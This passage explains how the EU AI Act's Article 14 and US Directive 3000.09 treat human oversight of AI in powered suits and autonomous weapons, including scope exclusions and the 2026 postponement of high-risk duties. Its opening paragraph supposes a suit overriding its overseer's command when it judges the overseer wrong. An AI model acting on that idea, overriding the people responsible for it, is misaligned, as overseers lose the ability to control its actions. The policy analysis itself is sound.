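The person assigned to oversee a powered suit may also not be its wearer. In a clinic, the overseer could be a therapist with a tablet. If the therapist wants the suit to continue and the wearer pushes against it, Article 14 doesn't specify whose command prevails. It also doesn't cover cases where the machine is right and its overseer is wrong, such as when it keeps a disoriented user from falling.

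The article applies only to high-risk AI. For physical products, AI is generally high-risk if one of the EU laws listed in the act covers the product, that law requires an outside body to assess the product, and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. When the act was adopted in 2024, the list included machinery and medical devices. The act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a European equivalent of MCAS would probably not be covered, however much authority it had.

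The EU AI Act puts civil aviation in a separate part of its list, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. The European Commission must still take the article's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply to powered suits about a year and a half before any Article 14 duties do.

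### Military systems

The US Defense Department reissued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must get understandable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator.

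The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot or to be able to cancel it. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether or not an operator can override it. "Appropriate" judgement could therefore mean deciding on each target or deciding hours earlier to switch the system on. Many autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as some operator-supervised defences against sudden attacks.

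The directive governs weapons and excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't regulate powered suits as such. A soldier who fires a rifle while wearing one still selects the target. If the suit aimed and fired a built-in weapon by itself, the directive would apply to that function, but it wouldn't determine whether the wearer could overpower the suit's knee.
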